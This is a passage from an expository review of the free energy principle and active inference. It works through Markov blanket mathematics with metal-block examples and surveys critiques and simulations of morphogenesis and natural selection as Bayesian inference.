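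Roman Leventov gives the fullest reply. *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle* (Leventov, 2023) relies on the technical sense of "belief". A goal is a probability distribution over future observations, and the agent chooses plans that minimise a quantity that depends on it. Perception and action may well use separate algorithms, but they are parts of one system, and a general theory should describe how they work together. In the exchange under Byrnes's post, Leventov concedes that describing a thermostat as an active inference agent is unhelpful, but maintains that it is not incorrect.

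Leventov wrote before Byrnes added the charge of contradiction, but his definition answers it. A planner with separate distributions for preferences and forecasts can want what it does not expect. It also avoids part of the argument about learning, because it can compare plans by simulating them in its model and need not learn by trial and error which ones succeed. But the reply works by doing what Byrnes recommends, storing preferences and forecasts separately and updating them differently. The two are then unified only by a shared mathematical form and a single score. The slogan that goals are beliefs about the future is then true only if "belief" no longer means something the agent takes to be true.

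### Three cases

A thirsty woman in a desert thinks there is no water where she sits and a 1% chance of some in a dry riverbed. Her preference prior gives 0.95 to drinking and 0.05 to not drinking. Staying has an expected free energy of 3.00 nats and walking has 2.91, which includes the value of finding out whether the riverbed has water. Separate distributions for her preferences and her beliefs correctly describe her as wanting water she does not expect. But these values give walking a probability of only 52%, and a small dislike of the heat would keep her where she is.

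To make walking twenty times as probable as staying, the preference prior would have to give not drinking a probability of about 10⁻¹²⁸. Yet she is 99% sure she will not drink even if she walks. The number makes sense as a measure of how badly she wants water, but not as an expectation in any ordinary sense. If she became certain there was no water anywhere, she would still be thirsty, though every plan would score equally badly on preference.

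An addict who expects to relapse, and regrets it, presents the opposite problem. If goals were just confident expectations about oneself, relapse would be the addict's goal and there would be nothing to regret. If the forecast and the preference prior are separate distributions, relapse can be probable under the first and improbable under the second. But this does not by itself explain why the addict relapses, if agents choose plans by their preferences.

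Many active inference models include another distribution, a habit prior, which makes frequently repeated plans more probable whatever their expected free energy. If the habit prior favours taking the drug by 20 to 1 and expected free energy favours abstaining by 1 nat, the addict has an 88% probability of taking the drug. An addict who knows this about himself will expect to relapse but prefer not to. This description is plausible, but it requires three distributions, and the modeller has to decide how much of the behaviour to attribute to habit and how much to preference. A strong preference for the drug could produce the same relapses, so the modeller would need other evidence to tell the two apart, such as the addict paying to have the drug locked away.

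A machine's preferences come from its designer. Suppose an engineer gives a greenhouse controller a preference prior centred on 21 degrees, and the heating then fails for a winter, leaving the greenhouse at 12 degrees. The controller should learn to predict 12 degrees but still prefer 21. If it used one distribution for both prediction and preference, and updated it on sensor data, it would gradually come to prefer the cold. The engineer therefore has to prevent sensor data from changing the preference, just as a reinforcement learning engineer keeps the reward function separate from the world model. The controller will pursue whatever preference distribution it has, even if that doesn't match what the engineer wanted.

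### One currency, but whose prices?

Writing goals as probabilities puts preferences and uncertainty in the same unit, nats, so an agent can weigh a better chance of food against a chance to learn something without a separately designed bonus for information. This is why the animal with one step remaining at the junction described earlier looked at the cue and not the wall. But how much information a drink of water is worth still depends on how sharply the preference prior favours drinking, as the woman in the desert shows. In a simulation, the modeller chooses that sharpness.

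Leventov admits that the free energy principle does not explain where an agent's preferences come from, and he treats them as an assumption that active inference adds. Van de Cruys and colleagues offer some sources: innate bodily expectations, actions repeated until they become habits, and goals that children adopt from parents and peers. People also favour situations in which they reduce error faster than they expected. These suggestions are reasonable, but most would work equally well in a theory that kept desires separate from beliefs. Natural selection can explain why animals want food and warmth whether we call the wanting a prior or a desire, but it is less help in explaining the hunger striker. Saying that a political expectation has gained more precision than hunger describes the outcome, but does not explain why this happened in one person and not in another.

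## The argument that whatever persists behaves as if it infers

In the examples so far, a modeller supplied the agent's model of the world and its preferences. Proponents of the free energy principle argue that anything that persists behind a boundary already has both, in the sense that its inside behaves as if it held beliefs about its outside. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022) reach this conclusion using the physics of random motion. They start by assuming that a thing exists and work out what it must then do, whereas many theories in biology explain what things must do in order to exist.

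### From persistence to inference

The argument starts from a system, meaning a thing together with its surroundings. The system's state changes partly through a regular flow, which depends on the current state, and partly through random fluctuations. Although the state keeps changing, the probability of finding the system in any given state may become constant. Friston and colleagues call this unchanging distribution the steady-state density, and they treat it as part of what it means for a thing to exist over some period. Animals grow and die, so the premise that the distribution is unchanging holds, at best, for part of an animal's life.

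In a steady state, one part of the flow runs towards lower surprisal, which brings the system back to its usual states after a disturbance. Another part, the solenoidal flow, circulates among states of equal surprisal, much as a frictionless pendulum keeps swinging with the same energy. Surprisal now depends on how often the whole system is actually in a state, because the steady-state density replaces the agent's generative model. In the earlier argument about the fish, what is rare for living fish could differ from what a fish's model treats as improbable. Here they can't differ, because the model is the true distribution by definition.

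The next premise is that a Markov blanket separates the inside from the outside. Given the state of the blanket, knowing the inside tells us nothing more about the outside. Proponents divide the blanket into sensory states, which the inside does not influence directly, and active states, which the outside does not influence directly. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, give the example of a bacillus, whose membrane supplies the sensory states and whose internal skeleton of actin filaments supplies the active ones. Blankets can also sit inside one another, as cells do in organs.

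The last premise is that a synchronisation map exists. Each blanket state has an expected inside state and an expected outside state, and the map is a function from the expected inside to the expected outside. If the map exists, anyone who knew the expected inside state could work out the expected outside state.

Da Costa and colleagues then assign each inside state a probability distribution over outside states, centred on the value the map gives. They interpret this distribution as a belief. When the inside is in its expected state for the current blanket state, the belief equals the exact Bayesian posterior and variational free energy is at its minimum.

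### Three metal blocks

Suppose three metal blocks stand in a row, each touching the next. The temperature of the first block is the inside, *μ*, that of the middle block is the blanket, *b*, and that of the third is the outside, *η*. All three are in degrees above room temperature. Heat flows through each contact in proportion to the difference in temperature. The end blocks also lose heat to the room at the same rate, but the middle block exchanges heat only with its neighbours. Apart from random fluctuations, the temperatures change at these rates:

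- Inside: b − 2μ
- Blanket: μ + η − 2b
- Outside: b − 2η

If the fluctuations are independent and have a suitable strength, the temperatures settle into a Gaussian distribution whose precision matrix (the inverse of the covariance matrix) has the rows (2, −1, 0), (−1, 2, −1) and (0, −1, 2). The two zeros are the entries that link inside and outside. Da Costa and colleagues show that a Gaussian distribution has a Markov blanket exactly when those entries are zero.

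Inverting the matrix gives a variance of 0.75 for each end block and 1 for the middle block, and a covariance of 0.25 between the two ends. Inside and outside therefore have a correlation of 1/3, so a warm first block is some evidence of a warm third block. Once we know the middle block's temperature, b, the correlation falls to zero and each end block has an expected temperature of b/2. If the middle block is 2 degrees above room temperature, we should expect each end to be 1 degree above room temperature. The synchronisation map is then the identity, since the expected outside equals the expected inside.

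Using the definition from Da Costa and colleagues, the free energy of the blocks is:

F = 2(μ − b/2)² + b²/2 + a constant

Half of the squared term is the divergence between the belief assigned to the inside and the true posterior. The rest of the formula is the surprisal of the inside and the blanket together. Free energy F is lowest when μ = b/2, and the first block warms or cools at the rate b − 2μ, which is minus half the slope of F. One can therefore describe the first block as revising its belief about a block it doesn't touch.

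The same mathematics extends to action. Da Costa and colleagues show that the expected active state, given the sensory state, also minimises free energy. They interpret the steady state as the system's goal, which would make being at room temperature the goal of the three blocks. They also relate the system's behaviour to that of standard engineering controllers, which push a quantity back towards a set point.

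If a fluctuation makes the middle block unusually hot, free energy jumps and then, on average, falls as the blocks return to their usual temperatures. Da Costa and colleagues call this decrease the essence of the free energy principle and explain that it happens because usual states have low free energy. They note an exception for systems with only circulating flow, where free energy goes up and down indefinitely.

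The inference in this example holds only for averages, because the inside temperature at any one moment is a poor guide to the outside temperature. Guessing that the two are equal gives an average squared error of 1, which is worse than the 0.75 from always guessing room temperature. Guessing the expected inside temperature given the blanket temperature, b/2, reduces the error to 0.5. To find that value, an observer would have to average the inside temperature over many occasions with the same blanket temperature. Da Costa and colleagues compare this to the way neurophysiologists average the brain's responses to a repeated stimulus.

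### When no map exists

With two blocks in the middle, the row runs outside, sensory, active, inside. The precision matrix again has 2 on the diagonal and −1 for each pair of neighbours. The inside and outside temperatures are still independent given the blanket, and without conditioning on it their correlation is 1/4. But given the blanket, the expected inside temperature is now half the active temperature, and the expected outside temperature is half the sensory temperature.

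Two states of this blanket can have the same expected inside temperature but different expected outside temperatures. When the active block is at 2 degrees, the expected inside temperature is 1 degree. The expected outside temperature is 0 degrees if the sensory block is at 0 degrees, and 1 degree if it is at 2 degrees. No function can map one inside value to two outside values, so the synchronisation map does not exist.

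Da Costa and colleagues prove that, in general, a map from expected internal states to expected external states exists exactly when any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state. If the couplings between the inside and the blanket take random values, this condition is practically certain to hold when the inside has at least as many variables as the blanket. It is not guaranteed when the inside has fewer.

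The row of four is not contrived, because in the equations of Friston and colleagues, too, the sensory states are independent of the inside given the active and outside states. Their 2022 version defines the expected states using the sensory states alone. In the row of four, the expected outside is then s/2 and the expected inside is s/3, where s is the sensory temperature, so multiplying the expected inside by 1.5 gives the expected outside. This change restores the map, but Friston and colleagues limit the straightforward use of their argument to things whose internal variables and active variables each outnumber their sensory variables, which is a narrower class than everything that persists.

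### Steps that did not follow

Da Costa wrote his doctoral thesis, *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2023), on the mathematics of the free energy principle, with Friston as one of his supervisors. In it, he recalls realising as a student that the principle was "a physicist's intuition" without rigorous foundations. Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2021), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, had meanwhile gone through Friston's original 2013 argument line by line and found several steps that did not follow.

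One problem was that papers defined the Markov blanket in different ways. Some required that inside and outside never influence each other directly, and others that they be statistically independent given the blanket. Biehl and colleagues proved with counterexamples that neither condition implies the other.

An example with three variables shows why. Suppose influence runs one way, from outside to blanket to inside, with rates of change of −η, 2η − b and 2b − μ and the same random fluctuations as before. Inside and outside again have a correlation of 1/3. Holding the blanket fixed should remove this correlation, but instead leaves one of −0.21, because the inside lags behind the blanket and still reflects its earlier values. If the inside is high for the current state of the blanket, the blanket has probably been falling, which suggests that the outside is low.

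Conversely, a blanket can hold statistically even when the inside and outside influence each other directly. Adding a circulating flow to the three metal blocks can make the inside change at a rate of 2b − 2μ − 2η and the outside at 2μ − 2η. The two ends then affect each other directly, and the outside no longer responds to the blanket. The steady-state density is unchanged, so the inside and outside are still independent given the blanket. Da Costa and colleagues include a similar example in their own paper.

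A second problem was that the original argument left out the solenoidal flow terms for circulation between different groups of states, which do not generally vanish. A later version assumed that some of these terms were zero. Biehl and colleagues showed that under this assumption, if the inside and outside also have no direct influence on each other, the sensory states cannot directly influence the inside, nor the active states the outside. It is then doubtful whether the words "sensory" and "active" still fit.

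The most serious problem was the original argument's claim that each inside state encodes a belief about the outside that equals the true posterior. This is impossible for the metal blocks, because the first block can be at 1 degree whether the middle block is at 2 or 0, and the two cases call for different beliefs about the third block. The original proof treated the divergence between belief and posterior as zero because its slope was zero, but a quantity can have zero slope at a nonzero value.

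The newer versions repair this. Da Costa and colleagues claim an exact match only for the expected inside state. Friston and colleagues go further and define the belief as the actual distribution of the outside given the sensory states, so its divergence from the posterior is zero by definition and free energy equals surprisal. Biehl and colleagues had already observed that the original claim becomes trivially true if the belief may depend on the blanket as well as the inside. The repaired argument is sound where its premises hold, but it proves less than it seems to. It was already known that a system in a steady state tends to return to its more probable states, and the argument adds only a reason to call the system's expected inside state a belief.

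Proponents have also changed the definition of the blanket. Da Costa writes that it should be defined by the whole paths that states follow over a period, not their values at one moment. Given the full history of the blanket and the system's starting state, the inside and outside of the one-way chain are independent after all. Friston and colleagues show that this independence follows from the absence of direct influence, even without a steady state. But the beliefs in their account still depend on the sensory states at a single moment. To get from paths back to moments, proponents rely on the sparse coupling conjecture that a blanket over paths implies a blanket over states in sufficiently large and nonlinear systems. Da Costa describes the existing proofs of this conjecture as partial.

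### How common are blankets?

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how often the premises hold. They studied weakly coupled linear systems, the simplest that could satisfy the premises, in which inside and outside affect each other only through sensory and active states. Even in these systems, they found that Markov blankets and the required limits on solenoidal flow occur only in a very narrow range of parameters.

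The systems that qualify lack the asymmetries between perception and action that we expect in living things. The metal blocks have a blanket because each contact works equally in both directions. Vision is more like the one-way chain, which had no blanket, because the sun affects a photoreceptor but the photoreceptor does not affect the sun. Aguilera and colleagues expect nonlinear systems to be no more likely to have blankets, since their parts depend on one another in more complicated ways.

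Their second objection would apply even to a system with a perfect blanket. The argument equates two rates: the average rate at which the inside changes for a given blanket state, and the rate at which the expected state of the inside changes over time. Suppose the middle metal block is at 2 degrees. The first block's expected temperature is then 1 degree, at which it tends neither to warm nor to cool, so the first rate is zero. But the middle block is itself cooling at an average of 2 degrees per unit of time, so the first block's expected temperature is falling by 1 degree per unit of time. The first rate therefore can't be used to work out how the supposed estimate moves.

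Proponents had by then weakened the claim, saying that the inference appears only on average over many repetitions. Aguilera and colleagues reply with a comparison from evolution. A population's behaviour may maximise fitness on average, but that average is little help in predicting what one animal, with its own history, will do next.

Heins and Da Costa, who both work within the free energy framework, responded to the first objection in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets* (2022). They agree that an absence of direct influence does not in general produce a blanket, and work out when it does. For a linear system with no direct influence between inside and outside, they consider a given outside variable and, for every other variable, multiply the strength of its circulating flow with that outside variable by its statistical dependence on the inside. The blanket exists exactly when these products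 sum to zero. This is guaranteed when there is no circulation between different groups of states, because every product is then zero.

They also argue that the condition should often hold in large systems. If each variable interacts with only a few others, both lists of numbers in the sum are mostly zeros, and their few non-zero entries are unlikely to fall in the same positions. For example, if two lists of 10 numbers each have five non-zero entries in random positions, there is no overlap about 0.4% of the time. If the lists have 1,000 numbers and still only five non-zero entries each, there is no overlap about 97.5% of the time.

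This makes blankets more plausible than the small examples suggest, but a strict blanket needs the sum to be zero for every pair of inside and outside variables, and large systems have many such pairs. In a physical system the non-zero entries would also cluster among neighbours, so any failures would probably occur near the boundary. Heins and Da Costa leave it to future work to find out whether realistic systems meet their conditions.

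### A test on self-replicating spots

In *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, Pearson (2026) carried out such a test on simulated chemical spots that behave rather like organisms. The Gray–Scott model describes two chemicals spreading over a surface. One is food, which the model replenishes at a steady rate. The other, the activator, turns food into more of itself and gradually decays. In some conditions the activator gathers into round spots that grow, divide, compete for food and die, although the equations contain no term for a spot, a boundary or a belief.

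Pearson used image processing to find the edges of the spots, which had a radius of about 21 pixels. For each spot, he used the average activator concentration in its core as the inside and the average in a ring just beyond its edge as the outside. For the blanket, he used the net flow, or flux, of each chemical across the edge. His main run gave 96,315 observations of spots from 500 snapshots, and he repeated the test on three further sets totalling 2,500 runs.

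If flux were a perfect blanket, inside and outside would be unrelated once flux was held fixed. Their correlation was between −0.23 and −0.24 overall, and holding flux fixed weakened it to between −0.18 and −0.19. The variance they shared (the square of the correlation) was modest to begin with, at less than 6%, and holding flux fixed removed about 38–40% of that. There were enough observations to leave no doubt that some relationship remained.

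Correlation detects only straight-line relationships, so Pearson also estimated mutual information, which detects any form of dependence. The table's last column gives the correlation that two Gaussian variables with the same mutual information would have.

| Held fixed | Dependence between inside and outside (nats) | Equivalent correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.075 | 0.37 |
| Flux across the edge | 0.130 | 0.48 |
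| Concentrations at the edge | 0.061 | 0.34 |

Holding flux fixed increased the dependence by 73%. Pearson explains this by noting that flux is a collider, a variable that two others jointly affect. The flow across an edge depends on the difference in concentration between its two sides. Similarly, if we know how fast heat is escaping through a wall, learning that the room is warm tells us that it can't be very cold outside, even if the two temperatures are otherwise unrelated. Concentrations at the edge are not a difference of this kind, and holding them fixed lowered the dependence by only about a fifth.

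Pearson checked whether crowding, the age of the spots or his method of finding edges could explain the result. The inside and outside remained dependent in every case, although the size of the linear effect varied. With a different method of finding edges, holding flux fixed again increased the nonlinear dependence, from 0.086 to 0.148 nats.

Averaging over a whole spot can hide dependence but cannot create it, so if the interior and exterior averages are dependent at a given flux, the full interior and exterior must be too. However, Pearson also reduced the blanket to a few numbers, and a complete description of the edge might separate inside from outside even where two totals do not. The regions he averaged over also depend on the state of the chemicals, and this could introduce some dependence of its own. He measured everything at a single moment, whereas proponents now prefer blankets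 defined over paths, and his equations omit the random fluctuations that the theory assumes.

Pearson did find one blanket that worked. When he held fixed the flux and a summary of the chemicals in a band about one radius thick around the spot, almost no dependence remained between the spot and anything beyond the band. This fits the argument that local interactions produce blankets in large systems. But he then drew circles of the same size in the gaps between spots, where there was no organism, and a band of 16 pixels was enough to separate them from their surroundings, compared with 24 for the spots. So any region where chemicals spread by diffusion has such a blanket, and having one does not distinguish the things that persist and reproduce.

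### Blankets in models and in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets to simplify reasoning with probabilities. In a simple model of inheritance, for example, once we know the genes of both parents, also knowing the grandparents' genes doesn't help us predict the child's. The parents screen the child from the grandparents in this statistical sense, but they are not a physical boundary around the child.

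Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues (2020), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, argue that the free energy literature conflates two notions. A "Pearl blanket" is a feature of a scientist's model and a tool for making inferences with it, while a "Friston blanket" is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. Pearl blankets have good empirical support but can settle few philosophical questions. Settling more of them, such as where a mind ends, could be possible with Friston blankets, but only under strong further assumptions. In a summary of the work, co-author Baltieri (2021) calls these assumptions additional metaphysical premises.

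The mathematics cannot provide those premises, because independence holds between variables, which someone has to choose. Pearson's spots had no blanket when he described their edges by flux but had one when he described a thick band around them, although the chemistry was the same. *There is no "inference within a model"*, a reply to Bruineberg and colleagues, goes further and argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for deciding whether the mind extends beyond the head.

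*The Markov Blanket Trick* (Raja, Valluri and colleagues, 2021) argues that the free energy principle is not the general principle its proponents claim, and that active inference cannot model every biological and cognitive process. As Pearson summarises the argument, a theorist can impose a blanket on almost any system after the fact and then redescribe its dynamics as inference, which makes the theory hard to falsify. This is easy to do with the metal blocks, which meet every premise. The conclusion that the first block infers the temperature of the third adds no predictions to those of the heat equations.

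Pearson's spots are a second example. He fitted a generative model to the spots and calculated their variational free energy over 689 divisions. It rose before a spot divided and fell afterwards, as it might if the spots were inferring something about their surroundings. A much cruder measure, the difference between a spot's profile and the average profile, followed almost the same curve, with a correlation of 0.93. Pearson does not count this rise and fall as evidence of inference, because anyone could calculate free energy in the same way whether or not the spots were inferring anything.

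### Law, tautology or method

Maxwell Ramstead, a frequent co-author of Friston's, replied to Raja and colleagues in *One person's modus ponens* (2022). He accepts that their argument is valid but rejects one of its premises, and says that newer work on the free energy principle provides a convincing response. In a paper from the same year, Friston and colleagues defend the principle by saying that it was never an empirical hypothesis. They call it "(almost) tautological" and compare it to the principle of least action in physics, from which one can derive the path of a moving body. On this view, as in the earlier comparison to calculus, experiments can test only the particular models that researchers build with the principle.

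This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but it means giving up the idea that the principle is a law about everything that persists. Friston and colleagues define a thing by the statistical separation of its inside from its outside. Applied strictly to Pearson's spots, that definition implies either that the spots are not things or that their boundaries lie well outside their visible edges. If a thick band counts as a boundary, the circles of empty background between the spots are things too. Neither answer contradicts the principle, but both show how far its notion of a thing can be from the ordinary one. Under the ordinary notion, whether a persisting object has a blanket is an empirical question, and some persisting objects do not have one.

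Treating the principle as a method also changes what counts as evidence for it. Researchers can use it to build models of animals without first proving that animals have Markov blankets. Biehl and colleagues say that their criticisms do not affect work that simply assumes an agent minimises expected free energy. The method deserves credit if its models predict behaviour better than rival models do, or if it leads researchers to good models they would otherwise have missed.

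As Friston and colleagues point out, the principle of least action does not tell anyone how to throw a ball. But a physicist can use it to calculate the ball's path from the ball's mass and the strength of gravity, both of which can be measured independently of the throw. Biologists seldom have such independent evidence for an animal's whole generative model, which was also the problem in the earlier example of giving to charity.

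## Merging theories of biological organisation

Biologists usually explain separately how a body stays warm, how an embryo takes shape, how an animal finds food and how its species evolved. In *Answering Schrödinger's question*, Ramstead, Badcock and Friston (2018) propose that all four are the same process, the minimisation of free energy, at different scales of space and time. The mechanism differs by scale. They suggest that brains minimise free energy by something like predictive coding, and that evolution does so by natural selection. The table lists what plays the part of belief, evidence and action in each case.

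| Process | Belief | Evidence | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeostasis | The body's expected condition, such as 37 degrees | Signals from sensors inside the body | Shivering or sweating |
| Development | A cell's estimate of its type or place | Chemical signals from itself and other cells | Moving and releasing signals |
| Behaviour | An animal's estimate of what caused its sensations | Sights, sounds and smells | Moving the body |
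| Natural selection | How common each kind of organism is | Survival and reproduction | No clear counterpart |

The last entry is a gap in the proposal. Animals change their surroundings, as when beavers build dams, but a population does nothing beyond what its members do.

The most valuable mergers in science predict something that the separate theories did not. Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism, for instance, predicted electromagnetic waves. A merger can also help by letting researchers use the mathematics of one field in another, but a merger that does neither is only an analogy.

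Theories of homeostasis and behaviour are the easiest to combine, because shivering and walking into the sun both bring a sensed temperature closer to an expected one. But shivering depends only on the present mismatch between the two temperatures, while planning a walk requires expected free energy.

*The Markov blankets of life* (Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar distinction, between "mere" and "adaptive" active inference. Two pendulum clocks hanging from one beam fall into step because each moves the beam slightly, so the state of one carries information about the other. This is mere active inference. Adaptive active inference also requires a model of what would follow from different actions. An animal that cannot swim needs such a model to avoid a riverbank without first falling in. Homeostasis and behaviour therefore share a formalism, but explaining one does not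 automatically explain the other.

### Blankets within blankets

Proponents link the scales with Markov blankets, the statistical boundaries described in the previous section. If a cell's membrane is its blanket, anything one cell does to another must pass through both membranes. One can then describe a tissue by the states of its cells' membranes and ignore the cells' interiors. If cells also affect only their neighbours, the outer cells of an organ may separate the inner ones from the rest of the body. These outer cells then form the organ's blanket, and each has a blanket of its own. Ramstead and colleagues extend the pattern up to whole animals and species, and down to large molecules.

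Kirchhoff and colleagues add that these boundaries need not follow the skin. The water boatman, an insect, breathes under water using air bubbles that it traps with tiny hairs. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its Markov blanket because it could not minimise free energy without them. This criterion seems too broad, since the insect could not survive without the oxygen in the pond either.

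Cells that each have a Markov blanket do not always form a larger system with a blanket of its own. Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown nested blankets emerging, and cite a simulation for that. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* (Palacios, Razi and colleagues, 2020) reports the simulation, which used 16 cells on a flat surface. Each cell could become one of three types, named internal, active and sensory after the parts of a system with a blanket. Every cell had the same priors about which signal each type releases and which signals it should detect from other cells.

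| Type of cell | Signal it releases | Signals it expects from other cells |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | Internal | Internal and active |
| Active | Active | Internal, active and sensory |
| Sensory | Sensory | Active and sensory |

Each cell starts out not knowing its type and infers it from the signals it detects. It releases the signal that fits its current belief and moves to where the signals better match its predictions. Signals fade with distance, to 37% of their strength after one unit and 5% after three. A cell that believes it is internal predicts that it will not detect the sensory signal. If it does, it can move away from the source or change its belief. Palacios and colleagues stress that "belief" is an "as if" description, like saying that a folding protein tries to minimise its thermodynamic free energy. By the standard of Kirchhoff and colleagues, the cells perform mere active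 inference, because they never compare possible futures.

The cells settled into a pattern with one internal cell at the centre, active cells around it and sensory cells on the outside. Palacios and colleagues had not specified how many cells of each type there should be or where they should go. The layers arise because signals fade with distance, so internal and sensory cells can avoid each other's signals when active cells lie between them.

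However, the priors already contained much of the result. The table specifies that one type of cell communicates with two others that do not communicate with each other, which is the pattern of a blanket. Palacios and colleagues describe the priors as "carefully crafted". Small random changes to the starting positions made no difference, but changing how quickly signals fade or how readily cells move altered the final arrangement, sometimes producing several internal cells. The simulation also covers only the last stage of assembly. Cells that start too far from the final arrangement may never form a boundary.

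Swapping the names "internal" and "sensory" also leaves the table unchanged, so a sensory cell at the centre with internal cells on the outside would fit the priors equally well. The outer cells have nothing to sense beyond the group, because the simulation contains no environment apart from the cells. Palacios and colleagues identify the blanket by the arrangement of cell types rather than by testing for statistical independence, as Pearson did with his chemical spots.

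In a second simulation, 16 groups of 16 cells arranged themselves into a larger pattern of the same kind. Each cell inferred both its own type within the group and the group's type within the whole, using the same table for both. Cells settled on their own types faster than on their group's type. To save computing time, Palacios and colleagues simulated the cells of only one group and assumed that the other 15 groups behaved like it on average. Every cell also had priors about the larger pattern, so the larger blanket did not arise from the smaller ones alone.

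Palacios and colleagues claim only that free energy minimisation can produce nested blankets given the right generative model, and the simulations support that. They also see a practical advantage over most models of pattern formation, which start with rules of movement and work out the resulting pattern. Here a modeller can write the desired pattern as priors and derive the movements. This gives cells and tissues a shared formalism, but it assumes the cooperation between cells that a theory of nested organisation should explain. Real cells don't always cooperate. A cancer cell multiplies at the expense of the body, which the simulated cells could not do because they all had priors for taking part in the group.

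### Development as inference

The cells of an embryo must build a particular body, which is harder than forming layers. Friston, Levin and colleagues (2015), in *Knowing one's place*, suggest that every cell has the same model of the finished body, encoded in its genes, and uses it to infer where it belongs. For each place in the body, the model specifies which signals a cell there should release and detect. This inference is difficult because the signals come from other cells, which are just as uncertain about their own places.

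In a simplified animal with one head cell and one tail cell, the cells can settle which is which by exchanging signals. Each type releases its own signal and expects to detect the other's. By chance, the first cell begins with a 60% belief that it is the head, so it releases 0.6 units of head signal and 0.4 of tail signal. If the second cell is the tail, it should detect 1 unit of head signal and no tail signal, so the squared errors add up to 0.32. If it is the head, it should detect the reverse, and the squared errors add up to 0.72. The second cell therefore comes to favour being the tail and releases more tail signal, which makes the first cell more confident that it is the head.

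Friston and colleagues simulated eight cells whose target was a simple body with a head, a middle and a tail. The cells communicated with four signals, and an external chemical gradient helped orient the body. They started in the same place with almost no information about what they would become. They spread out quickly and began to differentiate around the eighth of 32 time steps. Their total free energy rose briefly, then fell steeply. At the end, slight uncertainty remained between neighbouring parts of the body, but none between the head and the tail.

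The team then cut a partly formed embryo in two and duplicated the cells in each half to stand in for cell division. The cells lost some of their specialisation before rebuilding the whole body, although the half destined to be the head took longer. This resembles regeneration in flatworms, except that the experimenters supplied the extra cells, whereas a real flatworm must produce the right number itself.

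Other tests changed how strongly the cells responded to particular signals.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Weaker response to the external gradient | Cells fail to migrate properly and stay unsure of their type |
| Stronger response to the vertical gradient | The body is compressed from top to bottom |
| Doubled response to the cell's own signals | Migration and differentiation fail |
| Weaker response to the head cells' signal | The head is smaller |
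| Weaker response to the third signal | Cells in the middle of the body fail to differentiate |

These results suggest what drugs that interfere with signalling might do, but they come from a simulation of an invented animal. Friston and colleagues call their generative model "fairly arbitrary" and say they chose four signals largely for aesthetic reasons, as a parallel with DNA. They proposed fitting such models to measurements of real tissue. *Cognition as Morphological/Morphogenetic Embodied Computation In Vivo* summarises later work by Kuchling and colleagues, who also treat cells as information-processing agents in development and regeneration. *Active inference, morphogenesis, and computational psychiatry* (2022) again simulates eight identical cells that form a head, body and tail without dividing.

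Experiments on real tissue support the idea that cells work towards a target shape. Friston and colleagues point out that briefly altering the electrical connections between a flatworm's cells can make it regenerate with two heads from then on. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes flatworms whose heads disintegrate in water containing barium. The worms then grow new heads that tolerate the barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes. In newts, a kidney tube is normally 8 to 10 cells around in cross-section. When experimenters gave the cells extra copies of the genome, the cells grew larger and fewer of them formed the same tube. When the cells were large enough, a single cell bent around itself to form the tube.

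These animals achieve a normal result by unusual means, which is hard to explain if each cell follows a fixed list of instructions. But the experiments did not test active inference, which Pezzulo and Levin mention only as one of several theories that emphasise prediction. The newt is also hard to explain with the eight-cell model, in which each cell must find a different place in a pattern of eight. Palacios and colleagues used more flexible priors, which leave open the number of cells of each type but don't allow a cell to bend into a tube.

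*On a Model of Pattern Regeneration Based on Cell Memory* (2015) gives a simpler explanation of regeneration. Control cells remember the signals they used to receive, and the target shape is the one whose new signals match the remembered ones. This model also implies that changing the memory would change what grows back. The eight simulated cells in the free energy model similarly match detected signals to predicted ones, so the two explanations have much in common. The free energy model also explains how undifferentiated cells take on their types, which the memory model leaves to future work.

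That addition goes beyond an analogy and is a hypothesis about development. To test it, researchers would need to fit the model to real tissue and check whether it predicts the effects of blocking a signal better than a simpler matching model.

### Natural selection as Bayesian model selection

The simulated cells got their priors from programmers. Palacios and colleagues assume that real cells got theirs from natural selection, which they describe as Bayesian model selection. In statistics, this means comparing models by their evidence, the probability each assigns to the data, and favouring those with more. Palacios and colleagues treat each kind of organism as a model of its environment, and selection makes the better models more common.

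The comparison between natural selection and Bayesian inference has an exact mathematical basis. Suppose half the beetles in a population are green and half are brown, and green beetles leave three times as many offspring. If the offspring resemble their parents, 75% of the next generation will be green. Suppose a statistician gives two models a prior probability of 0.5 each, then makes an observation that is three times as probable under the first. By Bayes' rule, the first model's posterior probability is also 75%. The initial proportion of each colour corresponds to the prior, and reproductive success corresponds to the likelihood. Palacios and colleagues note that, under mild assumptions, the standard replicator equation for selection can take the form of a Bayesian filter, a procedure that updates probabilities as data arrive.

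This involves free energy only if green beetles leave more offspring because they are better models of their environment. With exact inference, a threefold difference in evidence is a difference in free energy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. But the arithmetic of selection does not guarantee that better prediction brings more offspring. A mule, for example, may live for many years in conditions that suit it perfectly, but it is almost always sterile.

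Proponents can reply that the evidence for a kind of organism is different from the evidence an individual gathers during its life. Palacios and colleagues relate the likelihood of a bodily structure to how common it is in a population. By that measure the mule's structure has a low likelihood, as it should. However, if evidence is measured by how common a structure is, the claim that selection favours models with more evidence only means that selection favours what becomes common. The claim becomes testable if biologists measure prediction and reproduction separately. For example, they could measure how well different strains of bacteria anticipate a change in their food, then check whether the better predictors grow faster.

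The comparison is also incomplete, because Bayes' rule redistributes probability among models already under consideration, whereas mutation produces new kinds of organism. A full account would have to explain both where new models come from and how they are selected.

Ramstead and colleagues combine the free energy principle with four questions that the biologist Niko Tinbergen asked about any trait. For birdsong, the questions are what singing is for, how it evolved, how a young bird acquires it and what mechanism produces it. Their proposed answers describe selection, development and behaviour as processes that minimise free energy over different lengths of time. They recommend developing hypotheses that address all four questions, simulating them and comparing the simulations with data.

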